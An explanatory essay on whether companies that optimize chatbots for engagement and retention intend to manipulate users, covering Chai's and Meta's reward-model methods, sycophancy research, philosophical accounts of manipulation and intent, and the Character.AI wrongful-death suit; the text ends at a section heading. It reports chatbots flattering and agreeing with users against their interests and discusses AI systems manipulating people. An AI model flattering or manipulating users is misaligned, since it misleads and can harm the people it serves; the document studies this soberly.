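# Whether companies that design chatbots for engagement intend to manipulate their users

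## Companion apps, engagement goals and the question of intent

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage plausibly. A companion app offers its chatbot as a friend, partner or character to relate to. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general chatbots, which people mostly use to ask questions and get work done.

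Companies of both sorts track engagement, or how much people use a product, and retention, the share of users who return after a set time. Plaintiffs, regulators and some researchers say that building a chatbot around these measures manipulates its users. Meetali Jain, the lawyer who filed the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies, estimates in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about suicide, delusions, dependency and other harms they attribute to chatbots. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. Character.AI said that it had settled the families' claims and taken steps to protect teenagers. Harm alone does not establish whether anyone at these companies intended to manipulate users.

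The two kinds of product overlap. ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", according to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, but people may use it that way. An automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of conversations. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group, whose members were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. Even one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users would be more than a million people.

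### What the companies sell

Character.AI built its business on free chat with characters that its users made. According to the market-research firm Sacra, a $9.99 monthly subscription bought faster replies, voice calls and group chats. Sacra's *Platforms vs Relationship-First Companion Apps* reports that the app had 20 million monthly users, who spent about 75 minutes a day on it, and that it also earned money from advertisements in its social feed. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that Replika is much smaller but relies more on subscriptions and earns more per user, and that Chai, a rival with over 10 million users, reached about $40 million in annual recurring revenue.

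ChatGPT has more sources of income. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced advertisements for the free version and for Go, an $8 monthly plan with more messages and memory, but not for the more expensive plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that the company also sells to businesses and charges software developers by use. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026. Advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year after a Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

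All of these models depend on people coming back. A customer who keeps a $9.99 monthly subscription for a year pays about $120, compared with $9.99 for one who cancels after a month. Advertising revenue is "directly tied to usage", according to the investor Moore (2025) in *The Great Expansion*. Moore also argues that AI's biggest change to consumer software is in how revenue from existing customers holds up over time. Investors assessing a young company with little profit have to rely largely on its growth and retention.

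A chatbot company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a free user who chats all evening may lose it money. The company can therefore truthfully deny that it chases time spent while still working hard to bring people back. This is roughly OpenAI's public position. In January 2026 it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had said that the company does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product is useful. It often does, but people also return to slot machines for reasons other than usefulness, and a log of visits doesn't show why someone came back.

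### From a business goal to a model's replies

Companion app developers have described in some detail how they pursue engagement metrics. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an account of work at Chai, defines day-X retention as the fraction of users who engage with the chatbot on the Xth day after their first conversation. It describes retention as the metric that "commercial entities will often aim to optimise".

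A developer cannot train a model directly on retention. Users return a day or a month after a reply, and no known formula connects the reply's wording to their return, so the training procedure cannot calculate how to adjust the model. Developers need a substitute measure that can score a reply immediately.

Chai used a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to score how engaging each reply was. The developers labeled replies in past conversations as engaging if the user kept talking or did not press the button for a different answer, and trained the reward model to predict those labels. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

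Chai tested this with an A/B test, a trial that splits users at random between two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. After thirty days, retention was 30% higher among users whose chatbot had the best reward model than among users whose chatbot had none. Among the weaker reward models in the same trial, one that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 24% and raised retention by 12%. Another, which predicted only whether the user would accept the reply, lengthened conversations by under 4% but raised retention by 25%. Lengthening conversations and bringing users back are therefore separate effects. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result from a test with about 6,700 users in each group. Next-day retention rose by 2.15 percentage points,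 while the time people spent in conversation did not change.

Meta has published the fullest account of the whole chain. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they state their goal as improving the breadth and depth of user engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much they do so once they have started. Annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. From their choices the team trained a reward model that gives each reply a score *r*, with the scores set so that

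probability that reply A beats reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means A should win about 73% of the time. The team then adjusted the chat model so that its replies scored higher, checked the result for safety and quality, and served the new version to about 10% of traffic for a week while another 10% kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch beat their predecessors, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, scored very well on the reward model but lost 2.9% in depth among real users. The team then limited how far it would push those scores.

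Flattery can enter at several points along this chain. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' good. Nie and colleagues found it in their thumbs-up data. Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when pleasantries and compliments are common, so a model that learned from thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. The team did not train the chat model directly on thumbs-ups, but still used them to help choose training examples. So at least one large company knew of the risk and acted on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically that if flattering replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies, training harder for high scores produces more flattery.

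It is disputed how much users' tastes are to blame for chatbots' sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreeable replies, often strongest where agreement was the right response. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than what users like. However, these were small models trained on published datasets, not on data about how often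 users returned to a live app, so the result is little evidence against the loop that Chai and Meta describe. It does weaken the excuse that chatbots flatter users simply because users want flattery.

A company can also choose retention as a metric for innocent reasons. The developers of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, repeatedly rewrite its standing instructions and compare the candidate versions mainly on next-day retention. *SAGE* (2026) gives their reasons: the app records retention automatically, clinical questionnaires are burdensome and many people drop out of them, and users of Ash who engage more also tend to show more improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. These are respectable reasons to use retention as a proxy for recovery, but the link between use and recovery may not hold once a company starts selecting for use, since new instructions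 can bring people back without making them any better.

### Memory and persona

Two features, memory and persona, shape the conversations users have with a chatbot. Memory brings facts about a user into later conversations. The app keeps notes, for example that the user has a sister called Anna and is afraid of flying, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives with a new message. The model does not remember these facts as a person would. A persona is a chatbot's character, tone and apparent personality, and it works in much the same way. On Meta's platform, the creator of a character supplies a name, traits and instructions, which the model receives with the conversation so far each time it writes a reply.

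Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and a consistent character makes for better fiction. Both also make a chatbot seem more like a person. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria (2025) objects to phrases such as "I remember" and to Replika's declarations of love. She argues that developers add human characteristics to encourage engagement, and she calls this a dark pattern, the usual name for an interface that tricks its users. A less visible effect of memory may be that chatbots agree with users when they shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

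The question of intent is different for a persona than for a reward score, because somebody has to write a persona and others can read the text afterwards. A habit that a model picks up from millions of ratings has no such author.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot, A and B, trained on slightly different batches of user ratings. It randomly assigns 100,000 people to each version. The next day, 41,000 of the people who used A come back, and 42,000 of those who used B. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 100,000 trials. Among ten million users, that one percentage point would mean 100,000 more people returning the next day, so the company releases B.

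Some weeks later, an employee reads a sample of conversations and notices that B flatters users more than A did. B praises weak essays and takes users' side in quarrels after hearing only their account.

The instruction "flatter the user" appears nowhere in the company's goals, its instructions to staff or its code. A manager asked for better retention, engineers trained two candidates, and the company kept the one that retained more users. The test does not establish that flattery brought the extra thousand people back, because B may also have been funnier or quicker. Irvine and colleagues found that one added second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. In a similar real case, OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had made the model, in the company's words, "too agreeable".

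ChatGPT's users disagree about who is behind its flattery and whether anyone intended it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online discussions in which many users call the flattery a deliberate business decision to keep people using the product, others call it a by-product of training, and some blame the users themselves. Leaving the users aside, there are four answers to test.

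- The company intended it, because its staff chose retention as the goal and adopted whatever raised it, flattery included.
- Nobody intended it, because everyone involved was aiming at a better product or a better number, and the flattery was a side effect that no one had foreseen or wanted.
- The system intended it, because training gave the model something like an aim of its own, and flattering people served that aim.
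- Intent does not matter, because on some definitions of manipulation it is enough that the chatbot influences people with no regard for whether they have good reasons to come back.

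## What counts as manipulation, and what kind of intent it requires

Which of these answers is right depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. Most place it between coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and rational persuasion, which gives her reasons. That range also includes nagging, charm, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, not all of which look like manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories into three rough families, according to whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them.

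Theories within one family can still disagree about intent, partly because an intent condition can require either an intention to influence somebody or an intention to do so by manipulative means. Every car salesman intends to influence his customers, but only some intend to do it by playing on a customer's vanity. A company that works on retention plainly intends to influence its users to come back, so disputes about chatbot companies are mostly about the means.

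### Trying to lead someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defends a definition that requires both intentions. He pictures a person as having three psychological levers, belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones that matter to her decision. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person's levers away from these settings.

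Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but there are others. Noggle imagines Hansel and Gretel, who have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks to get his way. He has told her nothing false, and she already knows what he wants. But he is manipulating her, because he is trying to make his preference count for more in her thinking than he believes it should.

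Reasonable people disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so the definition must specify whose standard applies. Noggle chooses the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the other person, for two reasons. First, lying works the same way, because someone who says what he believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Second, under any other standard people could manipulate others without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid people to do something they cannot tell they are doing. An action therefore counts as manipulation "if and only if the relevant intention is present".

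It follows that the same technique can be manipulative when one person uses it and not when another does. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment is giving therapy, while someone who uses it to instil desires that go against that judgment is manipulating. It also follows that sincerity is a complete defence against the charge of manipulation. Gillian Brock, another philosopher, asked Noggle about an advertiser who sincerely believes in his advertisements and uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle answered that this man does not manipulate, though he may be doing something else wrong.

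Noggle's definition has some uncomfortable results for companion apps. A founder who designs a chatbot to deepen lonely people's attachment to it is a manipulator if he thinks the attachment is bad for them, but not if he truly believes they are better off attached, however mistaken he is.

Some later definitions still require intent but loosen what the manipulator must intend. Jason Hanna, as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation, or at least some types of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. The influencer must choose the means on purpose, but whether they worsen the target's reasoning doesn't depend on what he believes. The sincere founder could therefore still be a manipulator. Massimo Renzo's more recent and stricter account requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with someone's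 efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short.

### Hidden influence

Much of the writing on digital manipulation starts instead from the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Susser and colleagues also require the influence to succeed, so an attempt that the target sees through is only attempted manipulation.

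It is natural to read targeting and exploiting as deliberate, and another of their formulations includes the word "intentionally". On that reading, they too require that a manipulator intend both to influence someone and to do it by exploiting a hidden weakness.

Chatbots seem to fit this definition well. A Chai user sees one reply, but not the three drafts that scored lower or the model that scored them. However, the claim that manipulation must be covert faces serious objections. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects cases in which people manipulate openly. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In another, Klenk's own, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth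 birthday approaches. She knows exactly how advertisers choose them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also objects to what the definition implies about victims. If hidden influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, whether a company manipulates its customers depends on how alert they are. A victim who could have noticed seems partly at fault, and lawmakers may prefer to educate users instead of restraining companies. This is a particular problem for chatbots, because many ChatGPT users already suspect that its flattery is meant to keep them using it. On the hidden-influence view, flattery that those users recognized as a tactic could not count as manipulation, even if it kept them using ChatGPT.

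Someone who thinks manipulation must be covert could weaken the requirement to an attempt to hide the influence. That would account for the case of the alert customer, but the father in Barnhill's example would still be a counterexample, since he isn't trying to hide anything.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a chosen method, and who disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. The manipulator must therefore intend to influence her, but he need not intend to mislead her, exploit her or hide anything. It is enough that he would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons at all.

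On Klenk's account, a manipulator need not lie. In a case Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician uses sound arguments to win over voters, but only because she has calculated that they will get her elected. She would have used slogans if they had worked better. Klenk counts her as manipulative. Noggle probably would not, since she isn't trying to make the voters' beliefs any worse.

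Klenk's own software example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. To find out whether the reminders are manipulative, ask whether the designers would have chosen them even if they had revealed no reasons for being mindful. If the designers would have, because they wanted engagement, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's text has the answers the wrong way round at this point, but his definition and the reason he gives leave no doubt about the meaning.)

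This definition is much easier to satisfy than Noggle's. Klenk accepts that it counts many sellers as manipulators, along with parents who get small children to bed by whatever works, but he holds that manipulation is not always wrong. His position is consistent, but it weakens the accusation, because a critic who shows that a chatbot company manipulates its users in Klenk's sense still has to show that the manipulation is wrong.

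Klenk later loosened the remaining intention requirement as well. *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) renames the idea "indifference", because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators when many are meticulous. He now requires only that the influence have a function, such as keeping users engaged, and that its means not be chosen in order to reveal reasons. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) gives YouTube's recommender as an example. The system wants people to stay longer only in a metaphorical sense, but what it optimises for is a fact. Klenk moved from intentions to functions because what any executive had in mind is usually only tenuously linked to what happens to a particular user. He concedes that his account risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

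### Machines that manipulate without a manipulator

In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post based on their earlier paper, the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson ask what it could mean for a machine to manipulate someone. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest in a video by how long people watch, and interest in an advertisement by how often they click. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but cannot stop watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

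Something seems to have manipulated at least the viewers who were repelled, but the engineer did not try to, and an algorithm doesn't seem to have intentions. We could drop the requirement of intention and define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, but that definition is far too broad. Pepp and colleagues give the example of Daniel, who is three months sober. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced him in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him.

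Pepp and colleagues solve this by adding a second condition. A feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of the reason it is there. The stranger's face doesn't meet the second condition, because its effect on Daniel is not why it looks as it does. The algorithm meets it, because it shows propaganda partly to keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and that the company has a duty to take precautions before releasing it.

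The invented company released version B of its chatbot because one percentage point more users came back. If B's flattery brought those users back by bypassing their judgment, then the flattery is in the released product partly because of that effect. On this account it is manipulative, even though nobody at the company asked for it or noticed it. If B retained more users because it was faster, the flattery is in the product by accident and doesn't meet the condition for manipulation.

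### The engineer in four states of mind

The engineer in the blog post is innocent because she knew nothing. Small changes to her story produce four different states of mind, which people often fail to distinguish when they say a company "meant" to manipulate.

**Purpose** is aiming at a result, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose the engineer wants viewers to be frightened because frightened people keep watching. If she thinks the videos will make people more afraid than they have reason to be, she is a manipulator on Noggle's definition and on all the less demanding ones, even if she takes no pleasure in frightening them.

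**Knowledge** is being practically certain that a result will follow, without aiming at it. Suppose the engineer tests the algorithm, sees that it shows people propaganda, and is sure it will keep doing so after launch. She regrets this but launches anyway because watch time is up. On a strict reading of Noggle's definition, she isn't manipulating anyone, because she isn't trying to lead anyone astray. A critic could reply that the propaganda is how the algorithm gets the extra watch time, so she has adopted it as a means despite her regret. It can be hard to tell whether a result is a means or a side effect, and harder still when a company makes the decision.

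**Conscious disregard** is knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A colleague warns the engineer that algorithms trained on watch time often promote material that enrages people. She believes him, skips the test that would have shown whether hers does, and launches on schedule. The philosopher Marcia Baron would count this as enough for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarises her view as requiring that a manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

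**Carelessness about reasons** is influencing someone without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons to act. In this version, no one warns the engineer, and she never thinks about extremism. She wants watch time to rise and doesn't care which videos raise it. Under Klenk's definition she is a manipulator, and she would be one even if the algorithm had shown people only harmless videos, such as cooking videos.

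Under Klenk's test, whether the original engineer was a manipulator depends on why she chose watch time. She thought her algorithm would lead people to things that already interested them. If she took watch time as a sign that people found the videos worth watching, and would have given it up on learning otherwise, she cared about their reasons and was not a manipulator. Another engineer who wrote the same code but cared only about the number would be one. OpenAI says it looks at return visits because a return shows that the product is useful. For OpenAI, the test is whether it would still have chosen features that raised return visits if it had learned that they made ChatGPT no more useful.

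Carelessness about reasons differs in kind from purpose, knowledge and conscious disregard. Those three are attitudes towards a bad result, while carelessness concerns how someone chose the means. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation may know that he is more likely to agree than if she said "10% die". She has to use some wording, and if she picked the figure to inform him, she is not careless about his reasons, even though she knows the wording influences him non-rationally. Neither Noggle nor Klenk would then call her a manipulator.

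The table sets out what each account demands and the least that would make somebody a manipulator in the engineer's story.

| Account | Intention to influence | Intention to use manipulative means | Least state of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | Yes | Yes, by the influencer's own standard | Purpose |
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on the natural reading | Purpose |
| Baron | Yes | No | Conscious disregard |
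| Klenk, carelessness | Yes | No | Carelessness about reasons |
| Klenk, indifference | No, a function is enough | No | None |
| Pepp and colleagues | No | No | None, and the manipulator is the algorithm |

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In computer science, Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that an AI system might carry out without its designers intending it. They describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on one definition, and ask how each dimension could be measured.

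A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues use diagrams of cause and effect to find such incentives. Take a recommender that shows a post *a* to a user in state *s* and collects a reward *r*, such as a click, and then does the same at the next step. The post shown now can change the user's later state, which affects later rewards:

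*a*(now) → *s*(later) → *r*(later).

A recommender trained to maximise the sum of its rewards over time has an incentive to change the user's state of mind, because that change can affect later rewards. Training that counts only the immediate reward removes this incentive. Longer horizons therefore leave more room for manipulation, such as making someone addicted, which no recommender can do with a single post.

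Many chatbots learn from a score for each single reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies also retrain their systems and adjust their settings, and that this outer loop can push a system with short-term goals towards whatever is most profitable in the long run. Chai's developers did something close to this when they scored single replies but compared their reward models by thirty-day retention. The long-term incentive came from how the company chose models, so it can't be found by looking only at how the model was trained.

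A system may not act on an incentive if its training is too short or its data too thin, so Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if, in performing it, the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They want to distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke. They do not attribute a mind to the system, and they insist that designers remain responsible. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopt the same definition and describe it as fully behavioural, meaning that it does not depend on the kind of computation inside the system.

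Of the several proposals for turning this into a test, the most concrete comes from Hal Ashton, who co-wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and drew on criminal law. In his basic version, a system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A chatbot might flatter a user who then comes back the next day. It had other replies available, and if flattery raised its scores in training, in a sense it benefited. But a model that learned only from scores on single replies may never have received any signal about next-day returns, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it foresees them. So on Ashton's test, the chatbot might intend its flattery to get a high score but not to bring the user back.

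Another way to test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose flattery no longer achieves what a system was trained to achieve. If the system stops flattering people and finds another way to gain the same influence over them, it begins to look as though it is planning. If it keeps flattering them anyway, the flattery looks more like a habit.

Covertness, the third dimension, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. The father in Barnhill's example fits neither description well, because his daughter does not welcome the guilt but he leaves her free to go. Franklin and colleagues also mention guilt trips as a reason not to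 tie manipulation too closely to covertness. It is also unclear what a user must be unaware of, since most people who use a companion app know that they are talking to software but know nothing about how the company trained it.

Harm is a difficult criterion for a different reason. On the usual account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so judging harm requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Without a companion app, a lonely person might have made new friends or just watched television. Leaving harm out of the definition creates problems too. Some researchers would class all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, whatever its effects, but that would include a program that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for learning, which is supposed to influence students.

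Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in the definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. There is no agreed way to measure a system's intent, so a rule that depends on it would be hard to enforce. But without intent in the definition, a system would count as a manipulator even if it did something covert, harmful and rewarding only once, while trying actions at random.

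### Where to look for an AI's intention

Lawyers can infer a machine's intention from other sources instead of testing the machine. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, lists four: the designer, the product or service, the user, and the foreseeable effects.

The designer is the obvious candidate for having the intent. Krook cites Replika's app store description, which invited people to "form an actual emotional connection" with an AI "so good it almost seems human". If the developers built the app with that in mind, he argues, they directly intended users and the chatbot to become friends. He adds that they may have indirectly intended to hold users' attention for long periods. The idea of indirect intention goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who imagined a hunter shooting at a deer while knowing that he is likely to hit King William II. The hunter is aiming only at the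 deer, but Bentham counts the king's death as indirectly intended.

"Likely" covers more than one state of mind here. A hunter who is practically certain of hitting the king has knowledge, in the sense set out above, while one who thinks there is a fair chance of it is consciously disregarding a risk. Calling both intentional hides a difference that matters for blame. Intending friendship, or even attention, is also very different from intending manipulation. Replika's description told customers openly what they would get, and many of them wanted it.

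A product's stated purpose and visible design are evidence of its goal even when nobody knows what its designers were thinking. A recommender built to keep people on a platform has that goal whatever its engineers privately hoped. This is close to Klenk's idea of a function and has the same limit, since it shows what influence the product is designed to have but not whether the means are manipulative.

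A user's intention matters when they use a chatbot as a tool, such as by asking it for help with a crime. Krook compares the chatbot to a murderer's hammer, which has no intent of its own. The user's intention is little help when the user is also the person being manipulated. But it could matter on a service such as Character.AI, where a user might design a character to prey on the other people who talk to it.

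The last place to look for intention is in foreseeable effects, which stretches the meaning of "intention" the most. Krook's example is a designer who wants to show people interesting content. She indirectly intends to draw them away from other activities, and it is foreseeable that some of them will become isolated. An effect is foreseeable if a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen it, even if nobody did. This is a standard of negligence, as Krook recognises, and a designer can fall short of it without having any of the four states of mind. Krook reads the European Union's AI Act as treating foreseeable results as intended ones, and he calls the reasoning circular.

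Krook also gives an example in which the four places lead to different conclusions. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which, according to his widow, had worsened his despair about the climate. Krook observes that the company's direct aim was an engaging, friendly experience and its indirect aim was to hold users' attention, which a user's death does not serve. On his reading, any case for intention rests on the argument that such harm had become foreseeable.

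### Does manipulation need intent?

One reason to require intent is that it can make an act much worse even when the physical effect is the same. Someone who accidentally knocks into a fellow passenger on a packed train has done nothing wrong, but someone who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door, so that he is late for his interview, has done something very wrong, though the push may feel the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to argue that people are not free to use non-rational influence deliberately just because some of it is unavoidable. Every chatbot has some tone, and any tone will affect people, but choosing a tone because it clouds their judgment is different from ending up with it unintentionally.

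Another reason to think manipulation requires intent is that calling someone a manipulator is usually a criticism, and it seems unfair to criticise people for effects they neither wanted nor expected. Noggle adds that a rule against manipulation can guide only people who can tell when they are breaking it.

The argument from accidents is weaker than it looks, because intent is not the only way to rule them out. Pepp and colleagues can explain why Daniel's stranger is not a manipulator without mentioning anyone's intentions. The argument from blame is stronger, but it relies on a definition that Noggle himself says is hard to apply. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, one must know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. This is so hard to know outside close relationships that Noggle thinks manipulation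 is poorly suited to blame and punishment, and would rather have people examine their own consciences. So the definition that best justifies blaming a company is also the hardest to apply to one. But companies leave more evidence than strangers do, because their designers write specifications, run tests and send one another messages about the results.

Some people argue that manipulation doesn't require intent, because the victim can suffer the same harm without it. Two companies' chatbots might give users the same undeserved praise for the same business plan, one because the company chose flattery to bring people back, and the other because the company kept whichever version scored best without looking into why. Both users now believe something false about their plans and may lose their savings, so it would be strange to call one manipulated and the other merely unlucky. Requiring intent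 also gives companies a reason not to find out why a version performs well, since they can't intend an effect they don't know about.

A defender of intent can answer that we often give similar injuries different names depending on whether they were intended. Killing a pedestrian is murder if the driver meant to do it, but not if he was looking at his phone. Likewise, the second company may owe its user the same compensation without deserving the same accusation. An account such as Baron's already covers a company that suspects the truth and decides not to look, because that company is consciously disregarding a risk. It doesn't cover a company that honestly never wondered. Klenk would call that company a manipulator if it cared only about the score, but he would have to say the same of most advertisers.

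Part of the disagreement goes away if being manipulated and acting manipulatively are two different things. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also by Klenk, distinguishes them and argues that each needs its own account. The victim's perspective is the right one for judging whether someone was manipulated. It is much less useful for judging whether any person acted manipulatively, which is where intent matters most. A chatbot could then manipulate a user even though nobody at the company set out to manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues would still hold the company accountable, but for the precautions it failed to take before release.

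## Character.AI: what its founders knew and aimed at

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both worked at Google, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened its app, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022. The people suing Character.AI have had to work out what the two founders knew, mostly from their careers, a research paper and podcast interviews. No court has decided whether the accusations against the founders are true.

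### The case in Florida

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots. He had fallen in love with one that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Gizmodo's *‘It Talked About Kidnapping Me’* quotes her complaint, which accuses the defendants of acting deliberately, alleging that they "went to great lengths to engineer" Sewell's harmful dependency on the app. Garcia also alleged "on information and belief" that they had targeted minors in deceptive ways. Plaintiffs use that phrase for things they believe but cannot yet prove.

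Her lawyers included an hour-long recording of a test account whose user gave their age as 13. The app suggested characters such as "School Bully" and "Step sis", and most of the conversations soon turned sexual without prompting from the user. The lawyers also noted that the company had rated the app suitable for ages 12 and over until summer 2024.

Garcia sued Character.AI, both founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Moen (2026), who writes for another app company, follows the case in *ai chatbot lawsuits* using the court dockets and filings. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects such as missing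 age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the chats. She also declined, "at this stage", to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

Conway dismissed the only one of Garcia's claims with intent in its name, intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Conway found no outrageous conduct and held that any such conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. She did not decide whether the founders had meant to manipulate anyone.

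The knowledge Conway did discuss was Google's. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the founders' model, after employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to what a chatbot wrote. Conway held that this could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman objects that Conway could not yet consider what either company had since done about the warning. A general worry that people read too much into a chatbot's words also falls well short of knowledge that a particular app, released a year later, is defective.

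The case ended before anyone could test that inference against evidence. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle several lawsuits, including those over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Garcia permanently dismissed her case that October, and the settlement terms are not on the docket. According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026.

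### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

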